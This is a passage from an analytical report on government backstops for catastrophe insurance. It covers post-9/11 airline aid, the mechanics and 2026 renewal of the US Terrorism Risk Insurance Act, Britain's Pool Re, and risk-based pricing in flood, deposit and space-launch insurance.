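Businesses received $23.3 billion, mostly from their own insurers. But insurance paid only about $7.5 billion of their $16 billion in property damage, and many small firms had little or no cover for lost income. Seriously injured civilians and the families of those killed received $8.7 billion, 69 percent of it from the Victim Compensation Fund. Dixon and Stern found that the fund's payments for suffering were well below what juries had awarded after plane crashes in the 1990s. But the fund paid far more than earlier victims of terrorism in the United States had received. Some of the people they interviewed thought that workers and small businesses had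 done badly by comparison.

### Rescue and expectation

The aid probably prevented a shutdown. The economy depended on the airlines, which would have breached their leases and loans within days without insurance. But this justifies the insurance and the cash more than the liability cap. Only American and United had lost planes, so other airlines faced little liability for the attacks.

The cap protected those two companies from the risk of a judgment many times larger than their insurance, a risk that could have made lenders refuse them credit. But an airline can keep flying in bankruptcy, as United did after it filed in December 2002. The cap may also have cost victims less than it appears. By September 2002, American's shares had fallen 78 percent that year and United's 81 percent, according to The Seattle Times (2002), so neither company could have paid much beyond its insurance.

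Nobody expected the cap before September 11, so it cannot have made airlines careless about the hijackers, but it could have affected later decisions. An airline considering extra security in 2003 had federal insurance from the first dollar, and it had seen Congress cancel any liability above airlines' insurance coverage after the attacks. Dixon and Reville (2005), in *National Security and Compensation Policy for Terrorism Losses*, argue that government compensation can affect the incentive to take security precautions.

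The relief probably had little effect on aviation security. Airlines had seen how many customers they could lose after an attack, and the *Aviation and Transportation Security Act* (2001) transferred responsibility for screening passengers, one of the main precautions against hijacking, from airlines to the federal government. An industry that kept control of its own safety would have more room to take risks if it expected the same relief.

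The evidence that airlines came to expect help is clearer, because a year after the attacks they were asking Congress for more. Armstrong (2002) reported in the San Francisco Chronicle that the chairman of the House aviation subcommittee opposed further bailouts but wanted the government to keep insuring war risks.

Congress has since made part of the 2001 rescue permanent. A December 2022 law lets the government insure an airline for up to 90 days if the airline's insurer cancels its war-risk cover. The premium is based on what the airline was paying under the cancelled policy, so after another attack it could buy federal insurance at the pre-attack price.

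## The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act: federal reinsurance without an advance premium

Congress arranged war-risk cover for airlines within days of September 11, but it did not help other businesses with terrorism insurance until the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) became law in November 2002. Private insurers sell the cover, and the Treasury promises to pay most of their losses after a large attack. Insurers pay nothing in advance for this reinsurance. If the Treasury pays, it can recover money later through a surcharge on business insurance, and the law usually requires it to.

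### The withdrawal of cover after 2001

Before the September 11 attacks, commercial policies generally did not exclude terrorism, so most insured businesses were covered for it. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) puts the insured loss from the attacks at about $59 billion in 2024 dollars. Reinsurers bore roughly two-thirds of that, or $39 billion, and then began to exclude terrorism. Without reinsurance, insurers would have had to bear the losses from another attack alone, so they began to exclude terrorism too. They could not exclude it from workers' compensation, which pays for injuries at work, because state laws require this insurance to cover terrorism and allow no limit on the amount.

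Besides the size of the loss, insurers faced the difficulty of predicting attacks. Jimi Grande of NAMIC, a trade group for insurers, says that terrorists, unlike natural disasters, adapt to whatever people do to protect themselves (Hemenway, 2026, *Senate Committee Sends TRIA Reauthorization to the Floor*). Records of past attacks are therefore less useful to an insurer than a century of hurricane records, because the next attackers may avoid the targets that owners have since protected.

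Supporters of the Act said the shortage of cover was stopping construction. Lenders often insist that a borrower insure a building against terrorism, so a developer who can't buy the cover may not get the loan. Congress wrote in the Act that the shortage "could seriously hamper" construction and property sales. Roundtable Weekly's *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization* (2026), from a property industry lobby, says the shortage delayed billions of dollars in transactions.

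The claim is plausible, but a delayed project is weak evidence for it, because the United States had been in recession for most of 2001 and developers had other reasons to put off new offices. Investors also doubted that the Act would help. *An Empirical Analysis of the Economic Impact of Federal Terrorism Reinsurance* (Brown, Cummins and colleagues, 2004) followed share prices through the events that led to the Act's passage. If a lack of insurance had been holding back profitable building, shares in construction and property companies should have risen as the Act became more likely. The effect on the industries studied, including these two, was mostly negative. The Act was at best neutral for insurers, since it removed their option not to sell terrorism cover.

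Brown and colleagues suggested that the Act might have displaced better private arrangements and lowered investors' hopes of federal aid after a future attack. The second explanation assumes that charity hazard already existed. But share prices are an indirect test. Investors may have expected the Act long before it passed, and many developers have no listed shares.

### How a loss reaches the Treasury

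Every insurer that sells eligible commercial policies must offer terrorism cover on materially the same terms as its cover for other losses. Eligible policies include most commercial property and liability insurance, workers' compensation and aircraft insurance, but not home insurance or professional liability. The Act does not set a price, and customers may refuse the cover unless state law requires it.

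The federal government can pay only if the Treasury Secretary, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security, certifies an event as an act of terrorism. The act must be violent or dangerous to life, property or infrastructure, and it must cause damage in the United States, with a few exceptions such as American aircraft abroad. Those responsible must have meant to coerce the population or influence the government. The Secretary cannot certify an act that causes less than $5 million of property and casualty losses. Since 2021 the Treasury has counted losses towards this threshold even if insurers will not pay them because of exclusions or deductibles.

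The industry's total insured losses from certified acts in a calendar year must then reach $200 million, the "program trigger". Each insurer also has a deductible equal to 20 percent of its premiums from eligible policies in the previous year. Above the deductible, the Treasury pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses and the insurer pays the rest.

Suppose an insurer collected $2 billion of eligible premium last year and loses $1.4 billion in a certified attack.

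| Step | Insurer | Treasury |
|---|---|---|
| First $400m (the deductible) | $400m | None |
| Remaining $1bn, split 20/80 | $200m | $800m |
| Total | $600m | $800m |

An insurer's deductible depends on all of its eligible premium, not just the part it charges for terrorism. A company that insures towers in Manhattan therefore has the same deductible as one that collects the same eligible premium on warehouses in Nebraska.

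The trigger can leave a small insurer with a larger net loss from a smaller attack. If an insurer with $100 million of eligible premium loses $150 million in an attack that affects no other insurer, it exceeds its $20 million deductible but receives nothing, because the industry's loss is below $200 million. If it loses $210 million instead, the Treasury pays $152 million and the insurer pays $58 million, which is $92 million less than it would bear in the smaller attack.

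The 2002 act had no trigger. Congress set one of $50 million for 2006, doubled it for 2007 and raised it in steps to $200 million between 2016 and 2020. The deductibles rise with premiums, without any action by Congress.

The programme covers at most $100 billion of insured losses in a year, including the insurers' own share. The Treasury is barred from paying for losses above that cap, and an insurer that has paid its deductible does not have to pay for them either. If losses exceeded the cap, the Treasury would decide how to scale down the payments, and policyholders would not receive the rest unless Congress passed a new law. The limit on nuclear liability similarly leaves no one obliged to pay for the largest losses.

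### The surcharge after an attack

The Treasury recovers its payments through a surcharge on every eligible policy in the country. Businesses that declined terrorism cover and customers of insurers that received no federal money also pay it.

If insurers' own payments total less than the industry's retention, the Treasury must use the surcharge to collect 140 percent of the federal payments that fill the gap. The retention is the average of all insurers' combined deductibles over the previous three years, and for 2026 it is $58.7 billion. The Secretary may also recover federal payments beyond the gap.

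In the $1.4 billion example, the Treasury must recover its entire $800 million, so it must collect 140 percent of that amount, or $1.12 billion. Insurers collected $327 billion of eligible premium in 2025. If the Treasury spread the surcharge evenly over a year of premiums at that level, a business paying $10,000 for its insurance would owe another $34. Customers of the insurer that had the loss would together pay only about $7 million of the $1.12 billion.

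The following table adds three larger attacks, each affecting insurers that hold half of the eligible premium. The $59 billion loss equals the loss from September 11 in 2024 dollars.

| Insured loss | Insurers pay | Treasury pays at first | Required surcharge | Claims above the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.4bn | $0.6bn | $0.8bn | $1.1bn | None |
| $59bn | $38.0bn | $21.0bn | $29.0bn | None |
| $100bn | $46.2bn | $53.8bn | $17.6bn | None |
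| $150bn | $46.2bn | $53.8bn | $17.6bn | $50bn |

After a repeat of September 11, policyholders would repay the Treasury in full through a surcharge equal to about 9 percent of a year's premiums, which would leave $8 billion for interest and other costs. After a $100 billion attack, the required surcharge would be smaller because insurers' payments would cover more of the $58.7 billion retention. Taxpayers would bear about $36 billion unless the Treasury Secretary chose to collect more.

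The programme is therefore only partly a subsidy to insurers. For most attacks, the government in effect lends money to American businesses in general and charges them a flat 40 percent, however long they take to repay it. Taxpayers provide true insurance only against the very largest losses. But insurers always receive their reinsurance free, since their customers pay the surcharge.

The taxpayer's share has shrunk as the insurance industry has grown. The industry's retention was $48.5 billion in 2024, and two years of rising premiums shifted another $10 billion of potential loss from taxpayers to insurers and their customers.

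### Take-up and prices

The Federal Insurance Office concludes that terrorism insurance is generally available and affordable. Among the package policies that small and medium-sized businesses tend to buy, those with terrorism cover account for about 78 percent of premium. By number of policies, the share at larger insurers was 92 percent in 2023 and 90 percent in 2025. For workers' compensation it is always 100 percent, because state law requires the cover.

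When insurers charge for terrorism cover within a wider policy, the charge is about 2.6 percent of the premium, or $260 of a $10,000 premium. About 31 percent of insurers include the cover at no extra charge. Owners of buildings at higher risk often buy separate terrorism policies, which account for 15 to 20 percent of terrorism premiums but a much smaller share of the cover.

Take-up has fallen somewhat, more so when measured by the amount of cover. The Federal Insurance Office could not tell from its data whether this reflected a general change in the insurance market or businesses deciding they needed less protection.

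These figures describe the market with the programme in place, so they do not show what would happen without it. The broker Aon told the Treasury that property terrorism prices had fallen by about 80 percent since the programme began, while take-up had risen by about 130 percent. But prices in 2002 reflected the shock of the 2001 attacks and would probably have fallen anyway. The market for aviation war-risk cover recovered enough that most airlines left the federal scheme in 2014, although aviation is a much smaller market. Most of the 18 comments the Treasury received in 2026 came from insurers, brokers, businesses that buy insurance, and their trade groups, all of which benefit from the programme.

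Workers' compensation offers a somewhat better test. If insurers had been avoiding employers with many workers in one building, those employers would have turned to the residual market, where states assign businesses that cannot find an insurer. The residual market's share of premiums stayed between 4 and 6 percent from 2007 to 2024. That is a sign of a healthy market, but the programme was in force for almost the whole period, so its effect can't be separated from that of other factors.

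The programme lapsed for about two weeks when Congress failed to renew it by the end of 2014. BOMA International (2026), which represents building owners, says borrowers faced technical defaults on their loans, lending slowed, and billions of dollars of mortgage-backed securities were at risk. It does not say how many loans were called in or how much investors lost. Congress was widely expected to act soon, so the lapse is a weak guide to what permanent expiry would do. But insurers had prepared for expiry. A coalition of insurance buyers told the Treasury that its members had received policies with "springing exclusions", which cancel terrorism cover if the programme ends while the policy is in force.

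Private reinsurers now sell more terrorism cover than they did in 2002, but this cover has grown more slowly than their cover for natural disasters. The evidence fits two explanations. Defenders of the Act can argue that terrorism remains hard to insure privately, while opponents can argue that nobody will pay a reinsurer for protection that the Treasury provides free.

Much of the worst damage remains uninsured despite the programme. Where state law allows, insurers may exclude nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks, and the programme reimburses them only for losses their policies cover. An office owner whose policy has such an exclusion would receive nothing for damage to the building from a radiological bomb, though employees' injuries would still be covered.

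### What insurers do with free reinsurance

Insurers earned about $64.1 billion for terrorism cover between 2003 and 2025, not counting companies that insure their own parent businesses. They paid none of it to the Treasury, which has never paid a claim under the Act. A single attack large enough to exhaust every insurer's deductible would cost the industry about as much as it collected in those 23 years.

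The missing premium has a clearer effect on where insurers take risks. Suppose an insurer covers so much property on one city block that its losses from an attack there would exceed its deductible. If it insures another building there worth $100 million, its own potential loss rises by only $20 million, and the Treasury takes on the other $80 million. A private reinsurer would charge for covering that $80 million, as Britain's Pool Re does for comparable cover, and the charge would discourage the insurer from concentrating its business on one target.

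The Congressional Budget Office has objected in its reviews of the programme that free reinsurance weakens property owners' incentive to protect their buildings or choose safer sites. Installing barriers does not lower the premium of an owner who already pays nothing extra for terrorism cover. A price of zero may be about right for a rural shop, though. Prices do respond to danger to some extent. In 2025 the average charge for terrorism cover was between 1 and 1.5 percent of the premium in some states and 3 percent or more in others.

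The programme has one advantage over the American nuclear pool, which caps each owner's payment. Under TRIA, an insurer keeps paying a fifth of its losses until the industry's total losses reach $100 billion, so it has some reason to limit even very large losses, for example by asking about a tower's evacuation plans.

Moral hazard is also less serious here than in an industry that causes its own accidents. Terrorists create the risk, and they cannot be made to pay for it. Police and intelligence agencies do most of the work of preventing attacks, so higher premiums could at best change where people build, how they guard their buildings and how many policies an insurer sells in one place.

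### The Boston Marathon bombing and the power to certify

On April 15, 2013, two bombs killed three people and injured hundreds near the finish line of the Boston Marathon. President Obama called the bombing an act of terror the next day, but the Treasury never certified it under TRIA. Property and casualty losses were probably below the $5 million threshold. The largest insured cost was medical treatment, which health insurers paid, and TRIA does not cover health insurance.

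Certification would not have brought federal money, since the losses were far below the trigger, but it could have changed what businesses received from their own insurers. A business that declines terrorism cover often has a policy that excludes only certified acts. If the Secretary had certified the bombing, that exclusion would have applied, and a restaurant with such a policy could have lost its claim for broken windows and days of closure.

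The Secretary's decision can therefore shift losses between insurers and their customers even when the Treasury owes nothing. After a large attack, billions of dollars in federal payments to insurers would also depend on certification. The Secretary would have to judge the attackers' motives, possibly before investigators had identified them.

### The 2026 renewal

The Act was originally due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress has renewed it four times, and it now runs until December 31, 2027. On June 29, 2026, the House voted 373 to 15 for H.R. 7128, which would extend it to the end of 2034. The sponsor, Mike Flood, called the renewal one of the "must-pass measures of this Congress" (*House Passes Congressman Flood's Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill*, 2026).

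The House bill also raises the threshold for certification from $5 million to $10 million for acts in 2029 or later, according to Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism*. Some reports confuse this threshold with the program trigger, which is the $200 million of industry losses needed before the Treasury pays. Roundtable Weekly's *House Financial Services Committee Advances Long-Term TRIA Reauthorization Legislation* (2026), for example, says the bill raises the "program trigger" from $5 million to $10 million, but a $10 million trigger would be a 95 percent cut.

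Raising the certification threshold would not save the Treasury money, because the Treasury pays nothing on losses below $200 million. The change would mainly affect exclusions. An attack in 2030 that caused $7 million of losses could no longer be certified, so businesses whose policies exclude only certified acts would keep their cover. The original bill, the *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026*, would have set the threshold at $25 million.

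Another change would set deadlines for the Treasury, which would have to publish a notice within 30 days of starting to consider an attack and would then have 90 days to decide. In the bill as introduced, an act that the Secretary had not certified by then could no longer qualify. But that version does not require the Treasury to start considering an attack, so the Treasury could still leave one like the Boston bombing undecided. The Treasury may announce that it is not considering an event, but does not have to.

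The Senate Banking Committee approved a separate bill, S. 4395, by 24 votes to 0 on September 17, and the full Senate passed it by unanimous consent on September 28 (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). It also extends the programme to 2034. As introduced, the Senate's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* otherwise only postponed the deadlines for collecting the surcharge, moving the last from 2029 to 2036, and left the certification rules unchanged. According to *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* (Rosanes, 2026), the two chambers' bills differ on key thresholds, so one chamber must accept the other's version or both must agree on a compromise.

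The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then must start again, according to The Indian Express' *US Congress lame-duck session explained*. The new Congress would still have almost a year before the programme expires. Insurers and property owners want an earlier decision because many policies that begin in 2027 will run into 2028.

Neither bill would make insurers pay for the reinsurance in advance. Insurers, lenders and property owners all want the programme, and taxpayers have paid no claims under it. The expected cost of a future attack falls on businesses that do not know whether they will ever pay a surcharge, so few people have a reason to oppose renewal. Members of Congress later used the Act as a model for pandemic insurance bills.

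### Cyberattacks and a separate backstop

The Treasury confirmed in 2016 that TRIA applies to cyber insurance written as part of an eligible type of policy. An attack must still meet the usual test for certification, and many of the most costly cyberattacks might not. A gang that holds a hospital's computers for ransom endangers lives, but it wants money and may not be trying to coerce the public or the government. An accidental software failure would not qualify, even if it stopped thousands of businesses at once.

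Attacks by foreign governments are harder to classify. The Act excludes acts committed in a war that Congress has declared, except for workers' compensation claims, but a state can do great damage without a declared war. The Secretary would have to establish who was responsible and what they wanted, which may take months. The Treasury also reimburses insurers only for losses their policies cover, and those policies may exclude catastrophic cyber losses.

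In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended that the Treasury and the federal cybersecurity agency assess whether catastrophic cyberattacks called for a separate federal insurance response. The Treasury asked for public comments later that year. In May 2026 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, was still pressing for a decision (FDD 2026). It told the Treasury that terrorism was probably a fraction of the risk that companies buy cyber insurance to cover, and that private reinsurers could not remove the limits on that market. It asked the department to recommend a standalone cyber reinsurance programme in its June report to Congress.

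The Federal Insurance Office made no such recommendation in its conclusions for Congress that June. It concluded that TRIA can cover cyber losses from a certified act, but that the variety of cyber losses complicates its use. Meanwhile, to measure the risk, the office had insurers estimate for its 2026 survey their losses from an attack on Ashburn, Virginia, a data-centre hub, including cyber losses, property damage and injuries to workers.

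It also modelled three cyber events that could hit many insured companies at once: a ransomware attack on an email provider, another on a widely used operating system, and the sudden withdrawal of the digital certificates that let computers verify websites. The Treasury and the National Science Foundation are setting up a research centre to help insurers model terrorism and catastrophic cyber risks. Better models could make private cover easier to price, but they would not by themselves increase insurers' capacity to pay for an attack that hit thousands of customers on the same day.

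## Pool Re and other schemes that charge in advance: can a premium follow tail risk?

The American terrorism programme gives insurers free reinsurance. Its British counterpart, Pool Re, has charged for similar cover since 1993, building up a fund of £7.4 billion and paying £634 million in claims. Charging a premium in advance makes those who benefit from a backstop contribute to it. But the premium encourages them to reduce the danger only if it varies with the risk, and nobody knows the risk of the largest losses well.

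### Pool Re's tower and the price of the Treasury guarantee

In April 1992 an Irish Republican Army (IRA) bomb wrecked the Baltic Exchange in London's financial district. Insurers then made terrorism exclusions standard, according to Insurance Age's *Pool Re seeks to boost take-up of terrorism cover by SMEs*. In 1993 another IRA bomb devastated nearby Bishopsgate, and Parliament passed an act that let the Treasury back a new reinsurer.

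Pool Re is a mutual owned by more than 100 insurers. They sell terrorism cover to businesses in England, Wales and Scotland, and Pool Re pays their losses above a retention. It pays only if the Treasury certifies, or a tribunal decides, that the event was an act of terrorism. Pool Re (2026) sets out the layers as they stood at the end of March 2026.

| Layer, from the bottom | Amount | Source of the money |
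|---|---|---|
| Members' retentions | £0.45bn | Individual insurers |
| First part of the fund | £0.45bn | Past premiums and investment returns |
| Catastrophe bond | £0.10bn | Investors |
| Private reinsurance | £2.75bn | 65 international reinsurers |
| Rest of the fund | £6.99bn | Past premiums and investment returns |
| Premiums already paid to the Treasury | £2.37bn | The Treasury |
| Guarantee | Unlimited | The Treasury |

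Pool Re counts the first six layers as £13.1 billion of protection for taxpayers. But £2.37 billion of that already belongs to the Treasury, which was paid it for providing the guarantee, so only about £10.7 billion would come from anyone else.

The guarantee works partly as a loan. Under HM Treasury's *2025 Retrocession Agreement* (2025), the Treasury pays once losses exceed Pool Re's own resources, and the two sides then discuss how Pool Re will return any repayable money. Insurers and their customers could therefore cover part of the Treasury's payment through later premiums, but the timing would depend on those talks.

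The Treasury has paid nothing so far. Pool Re's £634 million of claims came from 13 certified events. The Treasury also certified an arson attack in March 2026 that destroyed or damaged three ambulances and a synagogue in Golders Green, north London, but the claim fell well within the insurer's retention, so Pool Re paid nothing. Pool Re has paid only one claim in about a decade, for £787,000 in 2017.

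In return for its guarantee, the Treasury receives half of Pool Re's premiums and a quarter of its surplus. In the year to March 2026, these shares came to £131.9 million and £101.2 million, or £233.1 million in total. At that rate, the Treasury would collect enough to cover a £10 billion loss every 43 years. Both payments are fixed shares, so the Treasury does not raise its price when its own expected loss rises. The surplus payment depends heavily on investment returns, which brought Pool Re £493.5 million that year, almost twice its premium income. Pool Re therefore pays more for the guarantee when bonds do well, even if the risk of an attack has not changed.

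The Treasury does not normally collect its premium unless Pool Re has a surplus, so it might wait years for payment after a very large attack. Members also benefit from good years, and received £597 million in dividends between 2016 and 2025.

Charging in advance may have reduced the number of businesses with cover. About 95 percent of small and medium-sized British businesses have no terrorism insurance, whereas around nine in ten comparable package policies at larger American insurers include it. Price is only part of the reason, because American insurers must offer the cover, while British insurers have long sold it as an addition to the standard policy. Many small British firms also do not realize that they lack it. In April 2026 Pool Re began giving insurers a discount if they include terrorism cover in their standard policies for small businesses at little or no extra cost.

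### From postcode zones to a model of each insurer

For most of its history, Pool Re set prices by location. Its *Note for Members on changes to Scheme Documents* (2024) describes a tariff with four postcode zones. According to Insurance Journal (2020), Zone A, the most expensive, contained the City of London, the West End and Canary Wharf, while Zone B covered other major cities and urban areas.

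Pool Re adjusted these rates as its models improved. In 2022 it cut them by about 20 percent outside Zone A and by more than 30 percent in many non-urban areas, Insurance Journal reported. Within each zone, the rates still did not reflect whether a building was beside a likely target or a mile away from it.

The tariff also included a discount for businesses that assessed their own security with a Pool Re tool. The discount rose from 5 to 7.5 percent in 2020. Pool Re now reinsures £2.3 trillion of property and business income for £264 million a year, or about £115 for every £1 million. At that average rate, a 7.5 percent discount would save the owner of a £10 million building £86 a year, which might persuade the owner to complete the assessment but would not pay for a security barrier.

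In April 2025 Pool Re changed how it reinsures its members. Previously, members passed on individual policies and Pool Re had to accept them. Each member now has one annual contract covering its total losses above a retention it chooses. Pool Re models the risk of the member's whole portfolio and smooths changes in the premium. Members need to report their exposure only once a year, according to youTalk-insurance's *Pool Re members and HM Treasury give backing to modernised treaty model*.

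This should make an insurer pay more to cover ten towers on one street than ten equally valuable towers in different cities. Members have also chosen to keep more of the risk, raising their combined retentions from £275 million before the change to £452 million in April 2025 and £536 million a year later.

The contracts separate conventional terrorism from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Pool Re intended this to help members keep more of the conventional risk without taking on more of the risks that are hardest to model. The change did not cap the public guarantee, and Pool Re (2025) says cover above a member's retention remains unlimited. The Treasury had concluded in an earlier review that unlimited cover was essential, according to Insurance Insider's *Unlimited guarantee retained for Pool Re as members back Treasury findings*.

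The model appears to have changed each member's share of the premiums more than it changed the total. Pool Re's premium income rose only from £263.3 million to £266.7 million in the first year, when it still linked prices to the old scheme. It dropped that link in 2026. Pool Re says it aims to ensure that "pricing is fair between the Members", which requires it to rank their risks correctly but not to know how often terrorists will attack. Policy goals also affect prices. Pool Re cut its rate for business losses without property damage by 60 percent, partly because it wanted more businesses to have that cover.

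Some of Pool Re's income pays for inspection and advice. Pool Re completed six risk-management projects for large policyholders in 2025–26, and has since launched a tool that grades the security of a business's sites. Owners can show the results to their insurer, according to Professional Security's *Terrorism risk assessment*. The insurer decides whether a good grade lowers the premium.

Other countries' pools, which share experience through IFTRIP, the forum that publishes *The Terrorism Pool Index 2026* (2026), offer simpler models. Australia has three tiers based on postcode: the centres of its largest cities, other urban areas, and everywhere else. From 2016 its pool charged insurers 16, 5.3 and 2.6 percent of the underlying property premium, so the rate for a city-centre building was about six times the rural rate. Spain's Consorcio de Compensación de Seguros covers terrorism alongside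 floods and earthquakes. Its surcharge varies by type of property but not by location, so the rate for an office in central Madrid is the same as for one in a village. This is easy to run and spreads the cost widely, but it gives nobody a reason to choose a safer site.

### What a premium for tail risk contains

A premium for a rare disaster covers the expected loss, plus a margin in case the insurer has underestimated the danger and a charge for the capital that must be ready from the first day. Pool Re's catastrophe bonds show how large these additions can be. Investors in the £100 million bond it issued in April 2025 lose money if insured terrorism losses exceed £700 million, and lose everything at £1 billion. They receive 5.9 percent a year on top of the return on the cash they put up. Artemis, a trade publication, calculated that this was 2.32 times the expected loss in the bond's model.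 The expected loss was therefore about £2.5 million a year, and investors received another £3.4 million for the capital at risk and the chance that the model was wrong. Pool Re's two earlier bonds paid similar multiples, of 2.31 and 2.18.

The £2.75 billion of private reinsurance, which starts at £1 billion of losses, costs much less per pound of cover. Pool Re pays £46.4 million a year for it, or 1.7 percent of the amount covered. The price fell from £52.7 million the previous year, although Britain's official threat level rose to "severe" at around the same time. Pool Re attributes the fall to favourable market conditions, so market prices partly reflect how much spare capital reinsurers have. The private cover ends at £3.75 billion of losses, far below the point at which the Treasury's guarantee begins, so no market price exists for the risk that taxpayers carry.

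Pool Re holds no capital against that risk. Because of the guarantee, the regulator has set its capital requirement at zero. Pool Re (2024) says its members also avoid the "prohibitive capital reserves" that insurance rules would otherwise demand.

In *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions* (1970), Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind gave the classic argument for letting a state leave out the charge for bearing risk. They argued that a government can spread a loss over so many taxpayers that the cost of its uncertainty almost disappears. If 150 million taxpayers share a $50 billion loss, each pays about $333, and most would pay very little to avoid a small chance of that bill.

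Suppose the loss has variance σ² and *n* taxpayers share it equally, so each share has variance σ²/*n*². A cautious taxpayer would pay about *a*σ²/(2*n*²) to avoid that uncertainty, where *a* measures how much they dislike risk. The total for all *n* people is *a*σ²/(2*n*), which approaches zero as *n* grows. The total expected loss stays the same however many people share it, so the argument supports a public premium that covers the expected loss but adds no charge for risk.

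The result holds only if the loss is unrelated to taxpayers' other income. If the loss tends to occur when incomes fall, the total gains a second term, *a* times the size of the covariance between the loss and a taxpayer's income, and this term does not shrink as more people share the bill. A catastrophe can reduce tax revenue and increase demands for relief just when the government must pay on its guarantee. Lenders may also want higher interest from a government that already has large debts.

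This objection is more serious for larger losses. The United States government could borrow $50 billion, less than 0.2 percent of a year's economic output, without much difficulty. A disaster that cost several trillion dollars would damage the tax base, so a government that charged only the expected loss for covering it would be charging too little.

### The $50 billion layer

Leaving out the capital charge makes the remaining estimate matter much more. Suppose a single disaster would exhaust a $50 billion layer, and private investors would want an extra 5 percent a year for putting that money at risk.

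| Yearly chance of the disaster | Expected loss | Expected loss plus capital charge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $500m | $3.00bn |
| 1 in 2,000 | $25m | $2.53bn |

If a private insurer is unsure which of these probabilities is right, its possible prices differ by less than a fifth, because most of the premium pays for capital, whereas they differ by a factor of 20 for a government that charges only the expected loss. If the government charges $25 million when the true chance is 1 in 100, it undercharges by $475 million a year. If it charges $500 million when the lower probability is right, its customers pay 20 times the expected loss, and some may give up the activity or go without cover.

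It takes a long time to learn the yearly chance of a disaster from experience. Pool Re has gone 33 years without calling on the Treasury. The probability of seeing no disaster in that time would be 72 percent if the yearly chance were 1 in 100, and 98 percent if it were 1 in 2,000. It would take almost 300 years without a disaster to reject the higher estimate at the usual 5 percent level, and the hazard would have to stay the same throughout. The terrorism hazard has not stayed the same. Jonathan Gray, Pool Re's chief underwriting officer, says the danger has been moving away from large bombs towards attacks designed to hurt people.

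Engineers and security analysts can narrow the range of estimates by studying how a disaster might happen. Pool Re revises the frequencies in its model with help from government, private companies and academics. This is better than relying on the claims record alone, but it requires judgment, which insurers can dispute if they dislike the resulting price.

### When the law overrides the price

Floods are much easier to model than terrorism, but American flood insurance shows that a good model does not ensure that premiums follow risk. Congress created the National Flood Insurance Program in 1968 because few private insurers would cover homes against floods. For decades the programme based its prices mainly on a property's elevation and its zone on a flood map. The owners of two houses in the same zone could pay the same rate even if one house was much closer to the river.

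Its new pricing method, Risk Rating 2.0, applied to new policies from October 2021 and to renewals from April 2022. It estimates each building's flood risk from its distance to water, its elevation, the kinds of flood it faces and how often they occur. It also uses the cost of rebuilding. The old method largely ignored that cost, so owners of modest houses paid too much compared with owners of expensive ones.

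The law limits annual price increases on existing policies to 18 percent for most main homes and 25 percent for many second homes and business properties. If a family pays $800 a year and the full price under the model is $3,200, the premium will not reach that level until the ninth renewal. By then the family will have paid about $11,100 less than the full price. The Government Accountability Office estimated in 2023 that the median premium would have to rise from $689 to $1,288 to reach the full price. It expected that 95 percent of policies would get there only by 2037, and that the programme would miss out on about $27 billion in premiums as a result.

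Congress had tried to move faster. In 2012 it ordered the programme to phase out many subsidies, but it reversed much of the law two years later after homeowners protested against the increases. Louisiana and nine other states sued over Risk Rating 2.0 in 2023. The resistance is understandable, because people bought houses assuming insurance would stay cheap, and a sudden increase lowers a home's value as well as raising the yearly bill. But a subsidy for existing owners is harder to defend because it also makes staying in a dangerous place look cheaper than it is.

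The programme has had to borrow from taxpayers since Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Congress cancelled $16 billion of its debt in 2017, but further borrowing in early 2025 brought the balance back to about $22.5 billion. Congress has kept the programme going with more than 30 short extensions since 2017, and its authority to sell new policies lapsed for six weeks during the government shutdown in the autumn of 2025.

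American banks had a different political advantage. In the 1990s the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when a bank fails, replaced its flat rate with premiums based on risk. But a 1996 law stopped it from charging well-capitalized and well-run banks once its fund reached 1.25 percent of insured deposits. The fund stayed above that level, so more than nine in ten banks paid nothing from 1996 until the end of 2006. New banks could take in billions in insured deposits without contributing to the fund.

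Few banks were failing, so the FDIC's deposit insurance fund looked large enough, and Congress saw little reason to take more money from healthy banks. By the end of 2009 the financial crisis had left the fund with a deficit of $20.9 billion. The FDIC then made banks pay three years of premiums in advance, which raised about $46 billion when many were short of money. The industry eventually refilled the fund, but the premiums came mainly from banks that had survived. The banks that failed had taken their risks in years when cover was free.

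Pool Re's fund has no such ceiling, although its members receive dividends. A long quiet period would give them a good argument for larger dividends or lower prices, even if the danger had not changed.

### Setting the retention by risk

A government can also require companies to bear more of a loss when their activities are riskier, instead of charging them for the state's share. Congress took this approach to space launches in 1988. To get a licence, a rocket company had to show that it could pay for the "maximum probable loss" to the public, usually by buying insurance. The state offered to cover a further layer of losses without charging a premium.

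The FAA, the aviation regulator, calculates how much insurance each launch needs from the rocket's design and route and from the people and property that debris might hit. For harm to the public, the amount is the largest loss with at least a 1-in-10-million chance of happening. The company never has to insure more than $500 million of this harm, or less if the market won't sell that much at a reasonable price. Above the insurance, the government pays up to $1.5 billion, adjusted for inflation since 1989, if Congress approves the money. The company is liable for anything beyond that.

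Suppose one company's rocket flies over open sea and has a maximum probable loss of $30 million, while another company's passes near a town and has a maximum probable loss of $300 million. The second company must buy ten times as much cover. If a safer route would lower its maximum probable loss, the company has a reason to choose that route because it would spend less on insurance, even though the state charges nothing for its own layer of cover.

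This method still requires estimating a very small probability, but the resulting retention can be less sensitive to errors in that estimate than a premium. If doubling the size of a loss makes it four times as rare, a twentyfold error in the estimated frequency changes the retention by a factor of about 4.5 and the expected cost of a fixed layer by a factor of 20. This advantage disappears if very large losses are common enough that doubling the size of a loss makes it only twice as rare, because the retention is then also wrong by a factor of 20.

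The calculation also depends on the value the FAA assigns to each casualty. For more than two decades it used $3 million, a figure it had adopted in 1988 and had not adjusted for inflation, which made the required insurance too low. The $500 million ceiling is a more serious limitation. Once a launch reaches it, a more dangerous rocket does not increase the company's retention, so the requirement gives the company no further incentive to reduce risk where the potential harm is greatest.

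### Relative prices and absolute incentives

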